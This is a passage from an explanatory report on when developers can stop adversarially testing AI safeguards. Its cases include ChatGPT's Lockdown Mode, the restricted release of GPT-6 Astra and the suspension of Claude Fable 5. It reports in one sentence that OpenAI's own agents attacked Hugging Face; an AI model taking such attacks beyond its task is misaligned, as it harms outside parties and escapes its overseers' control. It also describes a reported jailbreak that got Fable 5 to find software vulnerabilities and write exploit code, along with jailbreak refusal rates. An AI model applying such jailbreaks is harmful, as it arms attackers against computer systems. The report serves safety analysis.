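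These limits make the system less useful in a different way than adversarial training does. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that disables live web access, file downloads, agent tasks and some other features. Users who turn it on can't get help with tasks that need those features, but other users lose nothing. OpenAI also labels some features as riskier and plans to remove a label once security improvements have "sufficiently mitigated" the risk, though it gives no number for that either.

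### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also limited access when it released GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after internal tests, the company could no longer rule out "Critical" hacking capabilities, a level defined in its safety policy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the classification on September 1. With suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person directing each step.

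The test results led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards before the public could use the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason, a July incident in which the company's own agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring. It released Astra on September 3 but, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), planned to give only a small group of testers its most advanced cybersecurity features. It planned to expand access later through a programme for people who defend computer systems.

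Test results help explain why OpenAI might not have wanted to rely on refusals alone. In jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, if attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one past Astra. Limiting access to the full capabilities means fewer people can make those attempts.

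The restriction also keeps the most advanced features from many legitimate security researchers, and OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might flag permitted work. Testers with access could misuse it or have their accounts stolen, so the developer still needs to monitor them.

### Fable 5 goes offline

In June 2026, Anthropic had to reopen its decision to release Claude Fable 5, which it had already launched. Before the launch, government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. Anthropic said that none of them had found a universal jailbreak and that many users thought the safeguards were too broad.

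Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* reports that the US government forced the model offline three days after the launch. The order used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended access for everyone. The personal blog baquir.is-a.dev, a weak source for the details, traces the order to a jailbreak that Amazon researchers found. They reportedly got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

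The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) puts the suspension at 19 days. That includes the time the government took to decide, so the repair itself may have taken much less. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that Anthropic trained a new filter to block the requests involved, and that the filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often.

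Users therefore lost all access for 19 days, and some found the model less useful after it returned. If traffic is steady, a 19-day shutdown blocks as many requests as a filter that wrongly refuses an extra 1% for 1,900 days, or more than five years. Many users could have switched to another model, but a business that depended on Fable 5 might not have been able to switch quickly. A developer deciding whether to accept a few more false refusals should therefore consider the chance that a weaker safeguard will lead to a shutdown.

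The government intervened even though no universal jailbreak had been found. If the account of the trigger is right, a much narrower jailbreak was enough. A developer needs to know which failures would make a regulator reopen the decision, because its own stopping rule may not cover them. It also needs a way to restrict a model for only some users. Anthropic couldn't separate the users covered by the order from everyone else, so it shut the model down for all of them.

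### Comparing the rules

Some tests end because the time or money runs out. For example, *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the Chinese company Tencent that attacks AI agents automatically and uses stopping rules to control the cost. The table compares this approach with the others.

| Rule | Example | When the developer can stop | What can go wrong |
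|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time or budget | Tencent's automated testing | The time or money runs out | Serious faults may remain |
| No new finding | No universal jailbreak in Fable 5 before launch | Testers find no failure of a specified kind | Other kinds of failure may matter |
| Attack-cost threshold | Microsoft's aim | An attack costs more than it brings | Some attackers don't want money, and costs can fall |
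| Minimum standard | FAR.AI's Minimal Standard | None of the listed techniques works | Attackers may use techniques that aren't listed |
| Risk threshold | The misuse safety case | Expected added harm is below T | The expert estimates may be wrong |
| Restricted access | GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber features | The remaining risk is acceptable for those with access | Legitimate users lose features, and approved users may misuse them |

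The same test can satisfy some of these rules and fail others. Suppose testers have two weeks and $30,000, and make 60,000 independent attempts without a success. They have met the fixed limit and found nothing new. The result suggests that a successful attack costs at least about $10,000 on average, which is enough to deter an attacker who would gain $5,000 but may not deter one who would gain $20,000. The system meets a minimum standard only if the attempts covered every technique on the list. To apply the risk threshold, the developer must also estimate how many people will attack and how much harm a successful attack would do.

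The rules also differ in what makes the developer start again. A time limit gives no reason to resume, so the developer needs a separate trigger. Under the no-new-finding rule, hardening resumes when someone reports a relevant failure. With an attack-cost threshold, the developer has to estimate the cost again when a cheaper tool appears. With a minimum standard, it has to test again when the list changes. With restricted access, it has to reconsider the risk each time it admits more users or gives the model more permissions. The misuse safety case is the only example in the table that sets both a trigger and a response deadline in advance.
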